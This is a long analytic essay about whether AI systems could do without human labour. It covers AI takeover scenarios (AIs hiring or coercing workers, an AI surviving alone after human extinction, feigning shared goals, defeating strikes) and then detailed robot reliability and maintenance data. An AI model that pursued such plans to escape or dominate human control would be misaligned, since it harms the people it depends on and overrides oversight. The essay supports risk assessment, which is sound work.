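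On this view, dependence protects people from extinction much better than from losing power. An AI that needs maintenance workers has a reason to keep them alive, but not to let them decide anything. Human rulers have always depended on farmers and builders, and many have ruled them by force. Even *One Does Not Simply Replace the Humans*, which stresses how hard people would be to replace, is consistent with this view, since it argues that an AI with almost any goal would probably do better to keep people around because they tend to provide infrastructure.

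### Hiring people

AI systems can already pay people to run errands. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise tasks and hire people to do them. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* describes how an agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an agent that hires people gains all their physical abilities, such as driving cars and moving objects.

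Workers are easy to find, and they may not know who is employing them. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, report that the site claimed 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of opening. They examined 303 listings, which offered a median of $25 per worker. Posters submitted 99 of them through software connections rather than the ordinary web page, but the site labeled every one of these posters as human. Some may have been human, since people can use software connections too.

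The number of jobs is much less impressive. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) analyzed 779 tasks from a snapshot taken on May 31. Only 72 were labeled as posted by an agent or bot, and these came from just 20 displayed names. Requesters had already canceled more than half of the 779. Nearly half of the tasks involved doing something in the physical world, and 37 percent asked for a photograph as proof, which an employer without a body could use to check the work. But delivering beer is very different from running a power station, which needs trained crews who turn up every day.

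An AI might not have to recruit those crews, because they already have employers. If it controlled a utility company, or the managers trusted its advice, it could send technicians their usual work orders and pay them from the company's income. It might not need superhuman intelligence either. Holden Karnofsky argued in the Cold Takes post *AI could defeat all of us combined* that AIs with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and command more resources.

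### Cameras and earpieces

Skilled workers are harder to replace than unskilled ones, so Cotra proposed a weaker milestone than full self-sufficiency. In her debate with Lee, she imagined people doing unskilled physical labor while wearing head-mounted cameras and earpieces, so that the AI could see what they saw and tell them what to do. The AI would supply the knowledge that a chip factory now gets from its specialists.

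Lee agreed that this could become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people can do at a reasonable cost. An AI could then make all the high-level decisions for a society, and people would carry out its instructions. He did not think people would accept this, and said he hoped they wouldn't.

Directing people through earpieces would let an AI get around the shortage of good robot bodies, but it would still need expertise that nobody has written down. A person with an earpiece can turn a valve as well as an engineer can, provided the AI has learned which valve to turn. Otherwise, the AI would still need the engineer.

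### How many people it would take

Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee did not dispute the figure. Cotra thinks the exact number matters a great deal, because once it fell to thousands or hundreds, she would worry that an AI could get by with "a small number of coerced people or willing defectors".

At roughly $50,000 each, 1,000 workers would cost $50 million a year, which a rich individual could afford. Ten million workers would cost $500 billion a year, so an AI would need to control a large part of the economy to pay them.

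Cotra asked Lee whether an AI civilization with millions of bodies could plausibly include only thousands of humans, with robots making up the rest. Lee said no, because if the AI needed a resource from a mine in Chile, somebody would have to be at that mine to do what the robots could not. The same applied to work on fiber-optic cables. He first suggested that the AI would need tens of millions of people, directed through earpieces, but later said he did not know whether the total would be millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

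Lee argues that scattered work takes more people than its total hours would require. If 1,000 sites each need a person for one hour a day, the work adds up to 125 eight-hour jobs, but it takes 1,000 people if the sites are too far apart for anyone to cover two. The number could be smaller if robots rarely got stuck, or if stocks were large enough that a stalled mine could wait a week for a traveling crew.

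The workers would also need food, medicine and housing, so a few thousand maintainers could not replace the rest of humanity unless robots provided these things too. An AI that ruled a working economy could pay its workers and leave farms and shops to supply them, but one that had killed almost everyone would have to feed its remaining workers itself, since wages are of little use when there is nothing to buy.

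Neither Cotra nor Lee had counted the workers. Cotra hopes her proposed map of who does which jobs would show how many people could die without affecting the AIs.

### One AI, a solar panel and two robots

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks a very capable AI could survive even if nobody were left to work for it. In his 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 1*, he considers whether such an AI could run on very little computing power. When a commenter objected that it would still depend on human industry, Byrnes replied with a thought experiment.

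In a thought experiment, everyone on Earth dies at the same moment. One AI remains, as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, running on a single chip connected to a solar panel. It remotely controls two robots, which search nearby houses for more chips and panels. Each additional chip and panel can run another copy of the AI. The robots also build more robots from salvaged parts and repair one another.

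Byrnes asks what would fail within weeks or months, as the commenter predicted. Solar panels can work for 30 years. He says chips reportedly last for decades, and the AI could make them last longer by keeping them clean and unusually cool. Hundreds of millions more chips would be available in data centers. The robots would not have to be especially good, since students have built fingerless, remotely operated machines for about $20,000 that can vacuum and cook a meal.

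The commenter answered that the generators supplying the AI would break down, leaving it without power within two weeks at most. Byrnes replied that he had included the solar panel so that the AI would not need the grid. Home solar systems often shut off when the grid fails, but he thought a resourceful electrical engineer could work around this with car batteries and other common parts, so his AI could too.

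The commenter had not realized that the AI's panel was independent of the grid. On that assumption, he agreed that the AI could rebuild supply chains from scratch, though painfully and slowly. He still maintained his main point, that AI systems relying on the grid would need months or years to become independent of people, and that this time could be valuable to anyone trying to stop them.

### Surviving is much easier than running an economy

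Byrnes's AI would at first live off what people had left behind, which falls well short of self-sufficiency in Cotra's sense. In her April post in Planned Obsolescence, she defines "adequacy" as the point at which machines can just barely keep a sector producing by themselves. No major sector has reached it. Tractors have made farming vastly more productive, but without people to do farm work, the tractors would stop and output would fall to zero.

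Two scavenging robots could survive without making a single chip, but not forever. Assuming unused chips do not deteriorate, a simple formula gives the time before they run out:

years of supply = number of chips × life of each chip in years ÷ number running at once

An AI civilization with 100 million chips that each last ten years could run a million at a time for 1,000 years. If it ran all of them at once, they would all wear out in ten years. A small colony would therefore have plenty of time to work out how to make chips, but fewer robots to do the work than a large one.

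The result also depends on how much computing each robot needs. A stock of 100 million chips could control 100 million robots if each needs one chip, but only 10,000 robots if each needs 10,000 chips. Building a chip industry would be much harder with so few robots.

Byrnes thinks the AI could simplify chip manufacturing. Today's manufacturers print patterns on chips with extremely complicated machines that use ultraviolet light. A beam of electrons can draw the patterns instead, with simpler equipment but far more slowly. Companies would never fill square kilometers of warehouses with millions of such machines, because the chips would cost too much, but an AI without competitors might. It would still have to make the machines and all their materials, and Byrnes does not estimate how many robots or years this would take.

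The first few years could be the most dangerous for the robots. Growing from two robots to a million would take 19 doublings, and each copy built from salvaged parts might be less reliable and precise than the one before. Suppose each of the two original robots has a 10 percent chance of breaking down in any month, and a working robot can always repair the other within the month. The chance that both break down in the same month at least once in five years is about 45 percent. If the fleet started with 1,000 factory-built robots, they would be far less likely to all fail in the same month.

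An AI might avoid this stage by taking over industry that was still running. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that a superintelligence could use existing robots to build better robot factories until it was completely self-sufficient. It adds that a handful of humans began naked on the savannah and built a technological civilization. They had a much worse start than an AI would have, but their bodies healed and reproduced without factories, and they had many thousands of years. The argument is stronger if people keep the factories running while the AI builds its own.

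### What workers could do about it

An AI that needed many people would have to keep them cooperating, which AI Impacts considers much harder than winning over a small group. Secrecy would be especially difficult. If 1,000 people knew the AI's plan and each had a one-in-1,000 chance of exposing it in a given year, the chance that somebody would expose it that year would be about 63 percent. With ten million people, exposure would be virtually certain. But most workers would not have to know the plan, because replacing a transformer is the same job whether a technician does it for an AI or for a utility company.

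If people did find out, they could strike. Its success would depend partly on which side could hold out longer. People need the grid too, for water pumps, hospitals and refrigerators, so workers who shut it down to stop an AI would quickly put themselves and their families in danger. An AI with its own solar panels and a store of spare parts might wait for the strike to end. One that depended on daily deliveries and repairs would have to negotiate or find a way to force people back to work.

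As automation reduced the number of essential workers, the AI would have fewer people to bribe or threaten. But each of them would be harder to replace, and a small group might find it easier to organize a strike. Cotra's worry about thousands of workers is therefore reasonable, but shrinking the workforce would not necessarily make it more obedient.

An AI could also pretend to share people's aims so that they willingly build its robots. The slow logistics described in *One Does Not Simply Replace the Humans* would give people time to notice, but they might see no reason to object.

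The three views differ on factual questions that evidence can help settle. One is how long hardware lasts. AI Impacts expects chips to last five to seven years and Byrnes expects decades, while Lee doubts that humanoids will soon be durable enough. Another is how often robots meet exceptions, which affects Lee's claim that people must stay close to the machines, and so how many workers an AI would have to control. The views also differ on how long power would last without crews and whether an AI could manage with solar panels alone. Cotra's forecast requires robots to take over building, including the supply of parts, while Byrnes's argument requires them at first only to salvage what people left behind. Both also require robots that can repair one another, which Lee expects to remain difficult and expensive for a long time. Together, these factors determine how long the system could run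 without people, and therefore how long an AI could withstand a strike.

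## How quickly robots wear out and break

Factory arms provide the best evidence of robot durability because companies have used them for decades. With regular service, an arm usually works for thousands of hours between failures, though often for far fewer hours than its maker advertises. Humanoids have a much shorter record, and no count of failures was published for the best-known factory trial.

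### What wears out in an arm

Each joint of a factory arm has a fast but weak motor. A reduction gear makes the rotation slower and stronger, so that the arm can lift a heavy part. The gear's teeth and bearings press hard on one another, and a film of grease or oil reduces the wear. According to ABB's *Data-based robot maintenance*, the bearings can still shed metal, which collects in the oil and eventually does permanent damage. Changing the oil removes this debris and protects the compact gears, which are the most expensive mechanical parts of a robot. Futrell notes that high temperatures dry out the grease, and that motors often overheat because somebody has entered the wrong load in the robot's settings.

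Cables run along or through the arm and bend whenever a joint moves. Their copper strands eventually crack, like a paper clip bent back and forth. Some arms also have toothed belts, which stretch and fray. The cabinet that holds the electronics usually has cooling fans, and if one fails, the electronics can overheat and stop the robot.

The batteries that protect an arm's position record are easier to avoid. Bartlett's *Extending the Industrial Robot Life Cycle* describes older sensors that tracked position mechanically and needed no battery. They were bulky and complex, and today's makers prefer battery-backed systems. An engineer who wanted an arm to survive long neglect could use the older design.

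Electrical parts also fail, often with less warning than gears. *Study on robots failures in automotive painting line* (Majid and Fudzin, 2017) reports that servo motors, which drive the joints, were the main cause of failure. Technicians can sometimes catch mechanical problems early. Motoman's *Steps for Proactive Robot Reliability and Safety* describes one test for spikes in motor torque and another for backlash, the free play in a gear. Neither test helps much with a power supply that fails without warning.

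### Service intervals in days of continuous running

Makers usually state service intervals in operating hours. Dividing by 24 gives the days an arm could run nonstop before service is due. The figures below for Yaskawa, a Japanese company, come from its MH24 arm manual on ManualsLib. The FANUC figures come from Futrell, and the ABB figure is for the oil in compact gears.

| Work | Interval in operating hours | Days of nonstop running |
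|---|---|---|
| FANUC: replace position batteries | 3,840, or one year | 160 |
| Yaskawa: add grease | 6,000 | 250 |
| FANUC: change grease and oil | 11,520, or three years | 480 |
| Yaskawa: change grease | 12,000 | 500 |
| ABB: change gear oil | 20,000 to 24,000 | 833 to 1,000 |
| Yaskawa: replace internal wiring | 24,000 | 1,000 |
| Yaskawa: replace position battery | 36,000, or at an alarm | 1,500 |

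Yaskawa's manual for a larger arm, the MH180, also on ManualsLib, gives the same grease and battery intervals, so they apply to more than one model. The two companies' battery intervals differ nearly tenfold, which suggests that the interval depends heavily on design.

An arm that works two shifts a day reaches FANUC's grease-change interval in three years, or in about 16 months if it works around the clock. An AI that ran its factories harder than people do would therefore have to service its robots more often or accept faster wear.

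The service intervals are shorter than most robots need. Since 2002, ABB has collected data on how its robots move, which it uses to estimate wear in each joint. It reports that this analysis usually finds fewer than 5 percent of a customer's robots in urgent need of attention. ABB sells the analysis as an alternative to servicing every robot on a fixed schedule, so it has an interest in the result. But lightly loaded arms can plausibly go well past their service dates. A fleet without technicians would still be at risk, because the few robots in urgent need of attention may include one that the whole line depends on.

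Regular service also prevents only some kinds of failure. Plant Services' *High-tech solutions for high-tech assets* describes an analysis of a six-jointed manufacturing robot and concludes that preventive maintenance resolves at best 3 percent of its failure modes, the different ways it can fail. Many of the others occur at random. Maintenance could still prevent more than 3 percent of actual failures, since a dry gear may be far more common than some obscure electronic fault. But the analysis suggests that if technicians left, a large fleet would have unrepaired random failures well before most of its gears ran dry.

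### What MTBF can predict

If a machine is equally likely to fail in any hour, whatever its age, the chance that it is still working after t hours is:

S(t) = exp(−t/MTBF)

A robot with a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 40,000 hours has about an 80 percent chance of running nonstop for a year without failing. Its chance of running for 40,000 hours, or about four and a half years, without failing is 37 percent. The average is longer than most robots run before failing because a few run for a very long time.

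If a production line has 100 such arms, each averaging 40,000 hours between failures, and any failure stops the line, it will run for an average of 400 hours, or about 17 days, between stops. It has roughly a one-in-six chance of running for a month without a failure. Even a line of excellent robots can therefore need a technician every two or three weeks.

The same arms would last much longer in a plant that could manage with 80 of them. The first failure would come after an average of 400 hours, the next about 404 hours later, and so on as the number of working arms fell:

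time to 21st failure = 40,000 × (1/100 + 1/99 + … + 1/80) ≈ 9,400 hours

That is about 13 months without repairs. An AI that expected to lose its technicians could gain far more time by rearranging its factories to tolerate failures than by buying somewhat better robots.

All this assumes a constant failure rate, which real machines have for only part of their lives. *Knowledge Informed Machine Learning using a Weibull-based Loss Function* (2022) describes the usual pattern for bearings, known as the bathtub curve. New bearings fail fairly often because of manufacturing defects or poor installation. The remaining bearings then have a low, steady failure rate for a long period, until wear makes failures more and more common. *Failure modes and downtime of radiotherapy LINACs and multileaf collimators in Indonesia*, a study of medical machines, explains that MTBF usually covers only the middle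 period.

Components of a particle accelerator show how misleading the average can be when wear dominates. In *Reliability Considerations for the Operation of Large Accelerator User Facilities* (2016), the components had an MTBF of about 494 weeks, but failures began to appear only after about 200 weeks and then accelerated. The study fitted them with a Weibull distribution, which adds a shape parameter α to the survival formula:

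S(t) = exp(−(t/τ)^α)

Here τ sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if α is 1 and rises with age if α is greater than 1. The accelerator components had an α of 6.1. At that value, fewer than 1 percent would fail in the first 200 weeks, and fewer than 1 percent would still be working after 700 weeks. With the same MTBF and a constant failure rate, a third would fail in the first 200 weeks, and about a quarter would still be working after 700 weeks.

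A robot's failure rate can also fall with use. *A Data-Assisted Reliability Model for Carrier-Assisted Cold Data Storage Systems* (2019) examined robots that move tape cartridges around a data library, a clean and predictable job. Their α was 0.76, which means their failure rate fell with use. They averaged about 581,000 cartridge exchanges before a critical failure, but by the same formula, half would fail within about 304,000. At one exchange a minute, that would be seven months, compared with an average of 13 months.

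Mean time between failures (MTBF) is a reasonable guide to how many repairs a well-run factory will need next month, but a poor guide to how many it would need after two years of neglect. The robot arms might fail less often than their MTBF implies at first, because technicians would have recently replaced the worn parts. Later they could fail much more often, as grease, cables and bearings of similar age wore out at around the same time.

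### What factories have recorded

Makers claim a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 40,000 to 100,000 hours for industrial robots, according to *The fake news about robots and their reliability* (Sickler, 2019). *Case Study on Reliability of Automotive Painting Shop Robots* (2015) used seven years of maintenance data from a car plant's paint shop to estimate each robot's chance of running for 10,000 hours without failing, which ranged from 15 to 62 percent. Since the study assumed a constant failure rate, these estimates correspond to an MTBF of roughly 5,300 to 21,000 hours. Even the best robot failed about twice as often as the makers' lowest figure implies.

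The comparison is not entirely fair, because one plant's robots may be older or work in harsher conditions than those the makers based their figures on. The plant may also have counted faults that a maker would blame on the user. But technicians have to repair those faults too, so the plant's figures are a better guide to how many technicians it needs.

If 100 arms all had the mean time between failures (MTBF) of the paint shop's least reliable robot, a line that stopped at any failure would run for just over two days on average. A plant that could keep working after losing 20 arms would last about seven weeks, or nearly seven months if every arm had the best robot's MTBF. These estimates assume that failures are independent and that the robots have power and materials.

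Fudzin and Majid (2015), in *Reliability and availability analysis for robot subsystem in automotive assembly plant*, made a similar calculation from seven years of maintenance records. The least reliable robot had a 38 percent chance of running for 5,000 hours without a failure. For a group of robots that all had to work, the chance was 2.8 percent. If a plant had two such groups side by side, the chance that at least one would run that long without a failure would still be only about 5.5 percent.

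Although these robots failed fairly often, technicians kept them running nearly all the time. The lowest availability, or share of time a robot was fit to work, was 99.41 percent. If the robot with that availability was the one with the 5,280-hour MTBF that Majid and Fudzin reported, each failure put it out of action for about 31 hours on average. The high availability is therefore evidence of good repair as much as of durable robots.

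The machinery around a robot can be less reliable than the robot. *Developing reliability centered maintenance in automotive robotic welding machines* (Alaka, Mpofu and colleagues, 2025) examined a welding cell at a South African car-parts supplier that was available only 70 to 72 percent of the time, when the company needed 97 percent. Over three years the cell had 460 maintenance faults, including 95 with its water supply, 80 with dressing the welding tips and 60 with clamps. The robot itself got stuck 50 times. The paper's separate tally of downtime is only about 77 hours over the three years, far too little to explain the low availability, so the fault counts are more useful than the downtime figures.

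Sickler makes the same point with data from more than 400 factories, in which robot cells ran for an average of 87 minutes before a stoppage. About 80 percent of the problems came from equipment other than the robot, such as conveyors and sensors, and robot breakage accounted for a small part of the rest. Sickler's company sells software for monitoring robot cells, so he had a reason to emphasize stoppages. Most stoppages were also short, and a person could clear them without replacing anything.

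### Why some robots last for decades

Robots can work for decades if people keep replacing the parts that wear out. Bartlett, of the Southwest Research Institute, describes three large robots that have stripped paint from military aircraft since 1991. They have had new motors, gearboxes, electronics and software, including two complete controller replacements. During one upgrade, the original gear reducers were no longer available, so engineers found a similar model from another company and made custom parts to attach it.

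Bartlett says makers typically support a controller for about ten years, and recommends replacing cables after about the same time even if nothing else needs changing. Owners who want to keep a robot longer should watch for parts going out of production and buy spares early. A robot's lifespan therefore depends partly on the supply of parts, and a fleet with spare controllers might outlast one with stronger gears but no spares.

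Most companies replace a robot when keeping it becomes too expensive. Starr, Kennedy and Wynne (1994), in *Imaging Technology for Robot Maintenance and Calibration*, found that robots in car factories began to show signs of wearing out after 10 to 15 years, with faults in their mechanical drives, electronics and controls. Majid and Fudzin recommended replacing one robot after only five years, because keeping it for a sixth would have cost 825,000 Malaysian ringgit, compared with about 766,000 a year for a new one. An AI that could not buy new robots would have to keep repairing the old ones long after a human owner would have replaced them.

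### Figure's trial at BMW

The American company Figure ran its second humanoid model, Figure 02, at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, for 11 months. Its job was to place three sheet-metal parts on a fixture, where ordinary factory robot arms welded them. It had about two seconds to put each part within 5 millimeters of the right position.

Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* gives three targets for the robot. It had to complete each cycle in 84 seconds, including no more than 37 seconds for loading. It had to place all three parts correctly in more than 99 percent of cycles on every shift. It also had to work each shift without an intervention, which Figure counted whenever a person had to pause or reset the robot. At full speed a ten-hour shift has about 430 cycles, so the accuracy target allowed about four bad loads a shift, and the robot would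 have had to recover from them without help.

Figure reported that by the end, the robot had run for more than 1,250 hours, loaded 90,000 parts and contributed to over 30,000 cars. It had walked an estimated 200 miles in 1.2 million steps. The hours and parts work out to one set of three parts every 150 seconds, well short of the target pace. Some of the difference may be time spent waiting for the production line, so the shortfall does not show that the robot was slow.

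The forearm failed more than any other part. It had to fit three directions of movement, wiring and electronics into a small space that was hard to cool. A circuit board in the forearm passed messages between the main computer and the wrist motors. In the next model, Figure 03, the company removed this board and the moving cables, and connected each motor controller directly to the computer. Flexing cables are also a common weakness in factory robot arms. The redesign shows how quickly a company can remove a particular fault found in a trial, though Figure has yet to show how long the new wrist lasts.

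Figure described the hardware failures as "minimal" but did not say how many there were, so nobody outside the company can calculate the robot's mean time between failures (MTBF). Five failures in 1,250 hours, for example, would give an estimate of 250 hours. Even no failures would be good evidence only that the MTBF was above about 420 hours, because a robot with a lower MTBF would have had less than a 5 percent chance of running for 1,250 hours without failing. Figure also did not publish the number of interventions, the robot's accuracy or the hours technicians spent on repairs.

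It is also unclear how many robots shared the work. In February 2025 Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, wrote that a "fleet" of its robots was performing operations for BMW. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune that only one robot worked at a time, and that until March it had practiced outside production hours. BMW would not say whether several robots took turns. If five robots had shared the 1,250 hours equally, each would have run for 250 hours.

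The trial showed that a humanoid could do a useful factory job, one shift at a time, for months, but it was a short test of durability. A robot running nonstop would reach 1,250 hours in 52 days, and a Yaskawa arm runs about five times that long before its first greasing.

### How long a humanoid would have to last

A factory arm stands on a fixed base and draws power from the wall, so its makers can use heavy gears and thick castings. A humanoid has to carry its own battery and motors, and a fall can damage several joints at once. According to *Humanoid Factors* (2026), the limits on a humanoid's working life include joint wear, cable fatigue, failing seals, heat, and people occasionally leaning on it or grabbing it for support.

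The more joints a robot depends on, the more often it will break down. Suppose a humanoid has 30 motorized joints and needs all of them to work. If each had an MTBF of 40,000 hours, the robot would fail every 1,333 hours on average, or about every eight weeks of nonstop running. Lee's example of a robot that breaks down once a week implies a joint MTBF of about 5,000 hours. His better case, one breakdown in ten years, would require about 2.6 million hours. A robot that could keep working with a weak finger or a stiff wrist could reach the same target with less reliable joints.

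Most laboratory tests are far too short to show how reliable humanoids are over long periods. *Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids* (2025) proposes a score for comparing a robot's joints with a person's, based on tests such as two minutes of walking and two minutes of lifting. It acknowledges that the score may not predict long-term reliability, and calls for eight-hour tests and measurements of the mean time between failures. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that the success counts in two humanoid projects do not measure performance over a working shift. In another project, robots overheated and suffered damage while researchers were recording fast movements.

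Some machines deteriorate noticeably within a day. The robot in *System Design for Maintaining Internal State Consistency in Long-Horizon Robotic Tabletop Games* (2026) had 20 recorded failures. Eleven came from hardware, such as a gripper that closed inconsistently, and nine from perception or reasoning. Minor hardware errors became more frequent after about five and a half hours of continuous operation. Twenty failures are too few to generalize from, but they are a reason not to assume that better AI would fix most failures.

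The largest commercial record comes from Agility Robotics, an American company whose humanoid, Digit, moves containers in warehouses. The Robot Report gives its total as more than 65,000 operating hours at nine customer sites. This is over 50 times the running time of Figure's trial, but reliability can't be judged from operating hours without the number of failures. Agility would have had one or two failures in that time if the MTBF were 40,000 hours, and more than 160 if it were 400 hours.

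Dynamo's *Agility Robotics humanoid*, an investor's analysis, says Agility assumes its robots will last five years and charges $8,500 a month for one, including software and maintenance. Dynamo calculates that the robot costs as much as human labor if it works about 330 hours a month. At that rate, it would work about 19,800 hours in five years, slightly less than the point at which ABB changes the oil in its gears. Agility pays for the maintenance, so it will lose money if its estimate is too optimistic. But the five years are a business assumption and don't indicate how many repairs a robot will need in that time.

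Figure's robot took nearly 1,000 steps per hour of operation. At that rate, the legs of a robot with a working life of 19,800 hours would have to last for about 19 million steps.

### How many technicians a fleet needs

The car-plant data allow a rough estimate of how many people it takes to repair robot arms. If 1,000 arms ran around the clock with the 99.41 percent availability of the worst robot in Fudzin and Majid's study, about six would be out of order at any moment. Having one technician constantly at work on each of those six would take about 52,000 hours a year, or 29 full-time jobs at 1,800 hours each.

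FANUC's scheduled tasks for the first year, adjusted for the longer running time, would require about nine more people. Looking over each arm for five minutes a day would require another 17. The total is about 55 people for 1,000 arms, or one for every 18 arms.

This figure is probably too high for the arms themselves, because most would be more reliable than the worst arm and a broken robot often stands idle while technicians wait for parts. But it leaves out the people who make the spare parts, as well as conveyors, clamps and welding equipment, which caused most of the faults in Alaka and colleagues' welding cell.

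On these assumptions, robot repair would account for only a small part of AI's dependence on people. American companies have installed about 37,000 industrial robots a year over the past five years (Black 2026, *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype*). Those 185,000 robots would need roughly 10,000 technicians. Cotra guessed that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, so most of them must do other work, such as supplying power and materials. An AI could hire or coerce enough technicians for a large robot fleet and still be far from running its own economy.

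Humanoids could need many more technicians. If each robot broke down once a week and each repair took eight hours, as in the earlier example of 100 million humanoids, 1,000 robots would need about 230 full-time repairers. If each broke down once a year, they would need four or five. The number of repairers a humanoid fleet needs could therefore vary about 50-fold depending on how often the robots break down, which neither Figure's report nor Agility's total of hours shows.

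### Data that would settle the dispute over durability

Some of the missing information may soon become public. Agility listed its shares in November 2026, and Black expects its quarterly reports to cover mechanical problems as well as sales. The company has contracts to supply 1,000 of its new fifth-generation robots for three years each, with deliveries due to begin in the first half of 2027. The reports would be useful only if they gave both the number of failures and the operating hours, defined what counts as a failure, and included the hours people spend on repairs.

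With 1,000 robots at work, Agility could measure their early failure rate quickly. To show with 95 percent confidence that the mean time between failures was above 40,000 hours, it would need about 120,000 hours of operation without a failure. At 330 hours a month for each robot, the fleet would reach that total in 11 days.

Wear takes much longer to measure, because running 1,000 robots for 120 hours each doesn't show what happens to a knee after 20,000 hours. Robots delivered in 2027 would reach 20,000 hours in about 2032, only four years before Cotra's ten-year date. A laboratory that ran joints day and night could reach that total in a little over two years, but its tests would leave out the dirt, collisions and falls of a real workplace.

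A different experiment could measure the effect of neglect. A company could service half of a group of similar robots as usual and leave the other half without grease, new cables or repairs until they stopped. The failure dates and the parts responsible would show how much of today's maintenance is precautionary and how much is needed to keep the robots running.

Lee's worry about elbow motors would be much less convincing if humanoids routinely worked for 20,000 hours and needed only a few hours of repair per 1,000. If owners had to replace major joints every few months, Cotra's forecast would depend much more on robots being able to do those repairs themselves.

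## How often robots need a person to get them unstuck

Sickler's factory data showed that exceptions, such as a part lying upside down in its box, are much more common than breakdowns. Even a humanoid whose joints lasted 20,000 hours could stop on its first morning because of one. Some makers now report that their robots fail only once in about 10,000 tasks, but they rarely publish how often a person had to step in.

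### Why a robot in good repair stops

Many stops begin with an object that is slightly out of place. For example, a gripper closes on the edge of a part, the part slips, and the next one lands on top of it. A robot with no routine for this either stops or makes the jam worse. Mobile robots have more trouble with their surroundings. Dust on a laser scanner can look like an obstacle, and a pallet left in an aisle can block the way. In fleets that get traffic instructions from a central computer, a robot may also stop when it loses its wireless connection, because it can no longer determine whether another robot is about to cross its path.

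After somebody presses an emergency stop or opens the gate to a robot cell, the robot typically stays off until a person has checked the area and reset it by hand. Engineers could let the robot restart itself, but the manual reset protects anyone still inside the cell. A factory with no people would not need this protection, though somebody would have to change the controls before everyone left. Counting these resets would therefore overstate how much help robots need to keep running.

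In a crowded place, one problem can cause several more. In Gasgoo's *AgiBot's Convenience Store Test* (2026), Ren Guanghui, a vice president at the Chinese robot maker AGIBOT, gives examples from a store. A robot restocking shelves may block the spot where customers collect their orders, and a robot cleaning the floor may close an aisle. Either can delay a series of deliveries.

### From a success rate to a month of work

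Makers usually report the share of cycles in which a robot succeeds. Figure's target for its humanoid at BMW, for example, was more than 99 percent, with a cycle of 84 seconds. If a robot fails with probability p in each cycle, the first failure comes after 1/p cycles on average. At 99 percent success, that is 100 cycles, or 2.3 hours. The robot would have about a 1 percent chance of finishing a ten-hour shift without a failure.

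The chance of completing n cycles without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Thirty days of nonstop work at 84 seconds a cycle comes to about 30,900 cycles. For an even chance of getting through them all, the failure rate has to be:

p ≈ 0.693/n ≈ 1/45,000

A robot that succeeds 99 percent of the time fails about 450 times too often to meet this standard. But a failure needs a person only if the robot cannot put it right. If r is the share of failures the robot fixes by itself, then:

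unrecovered failure rate = p × (1 − r)

The less often a robot fails, the smaller the share of its failures it has to fix itself to have a 50% chance of working for 30 days without human help.

| Success rate per 84-second cycle | Average time to first failure | Share of failures the robot must fix itself |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 70 minutes | 99.9% |
| 99% | 2.3 hours | 99.8% |
| 99.9% | 23 hours | 97.8% |
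| 99.99% | 9.7 days | 78% |

Trying again can help a great deal. If each attempt were equally likely to succeed, one retry would turn one failure in 100 into one in 10,000, and two retries into one in a million. But the cause of the first failure often remains. Suppose a retry fixes nine out of ten failures, and the tenth has a lasting cause, such as a bent part. Retries would then lengthen the average run from 2.3 hours to about 23, however many times the robot tried. To do better, the robot would have to try something different, such as setting the bent part aside.

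Human workers rely on this kind of recovery too. Christa, in *Humanoid Robotics Leap to 98 Percent Success Rate in Assembly*, reports that the Chinese phone and car maker Xiaomi put its humanoids' success rate at one assembly station at 98 percent, one percentage point below the human level. People therefore fail about once in 100 attempts, or roughly once every two hours at the 76-second cycle Xiaomi used in an earlier trial. A worker who fumbles a nut picks up another one without help. A robot that recovered as well as a person could work unattended for a long time, even if it were just as clumsy.

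### Xiaomi's and AGIBOT's factory trials

In March 2026, two Xiaomi humanoids fitted nuts at the company's car plant in a three-hour trial, with a success rate of 90.2 percent, according to TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot 'Interns' Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test* (2026). At 76 seconds a cycle, one station would have had about 14 failures in that time. By July, Xiaomi had reached 98 percent on some tasks, as TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026) reports. The failure rate on those tasks was about a fifth of the rate in the March trial.

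In November Xiaomi announced that its humanoids had completed their first full eight-hour shift, on a different job. *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory* (Maxam, 2026) describes two humanoids taking side covers for center consoles out of bins and placing them on racks, with help from other mobile robots. Xiaomi says the humanoids corrected their own errors all day without human intervention. *Xiaomi Discloses Dual-Line Robotics Progress* (Gasgoo, 2026) reports that they met the station's production requirements for the day. But Xiaomi did not say how many covers they sorted or how often they failed.

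If the Xiaomi result is accurate, it is a real advance over a supervised three-hour trial, but one shift is too short to show how often the robots need help. A system that needed a person every eight hours on average would still finish an eight-hour shift without help 37 percent of the time. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the average time between interventions is longer than a week would take about three weeks of nonstop work without one. The shift may also be unrepresentative, because Xiaomi could choose which one to publicize.

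AGIBOT has released more figures from a factory in Nanchang, where its G2 robots load tablet computers into testing machines. In April, CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026) reported 2,283 tasks without an error. The true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 760.

AGIBOT's April announcement gives a success rate of over 99.9 percent in the version distributed through a newswire (AGIBOT, 2026) and over 99 percent in the version on the company's website. Both can be true, but they suggest very different amounts of human work. At about 20 seconds per task, a robot with a 99.9 percent success rate would fail every five and a half hours on average, and one with a 99 percent rate would fail every 33 minutes. The newswire version also says the system lost less than 4 percent of its time to downtime over 140 hours. That could be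 up to 5.6 hours of stoppages, from one serious fault or more than 160 two-minute jams.

The best result came in June, when AGIBOT (2026) broadcast several robots working at the same factory for six days. They ran for more than 64 hours and performed 64,828 tasks with 99.99 percent success, which implies between about three and ten failures. A robot that took 20 seconds per task and failed once in 10,000 tasks would work for about 56 hours between failures. To have an even chance of working continuously for a month without a failure, it would need a failure rate of one in 187,000 tasks. A faster robot would need an even lower rate because it would perform more tasks in that time. AGIBOT did not report how often people intervened, but human operators were working on the same line and were close enough to help.

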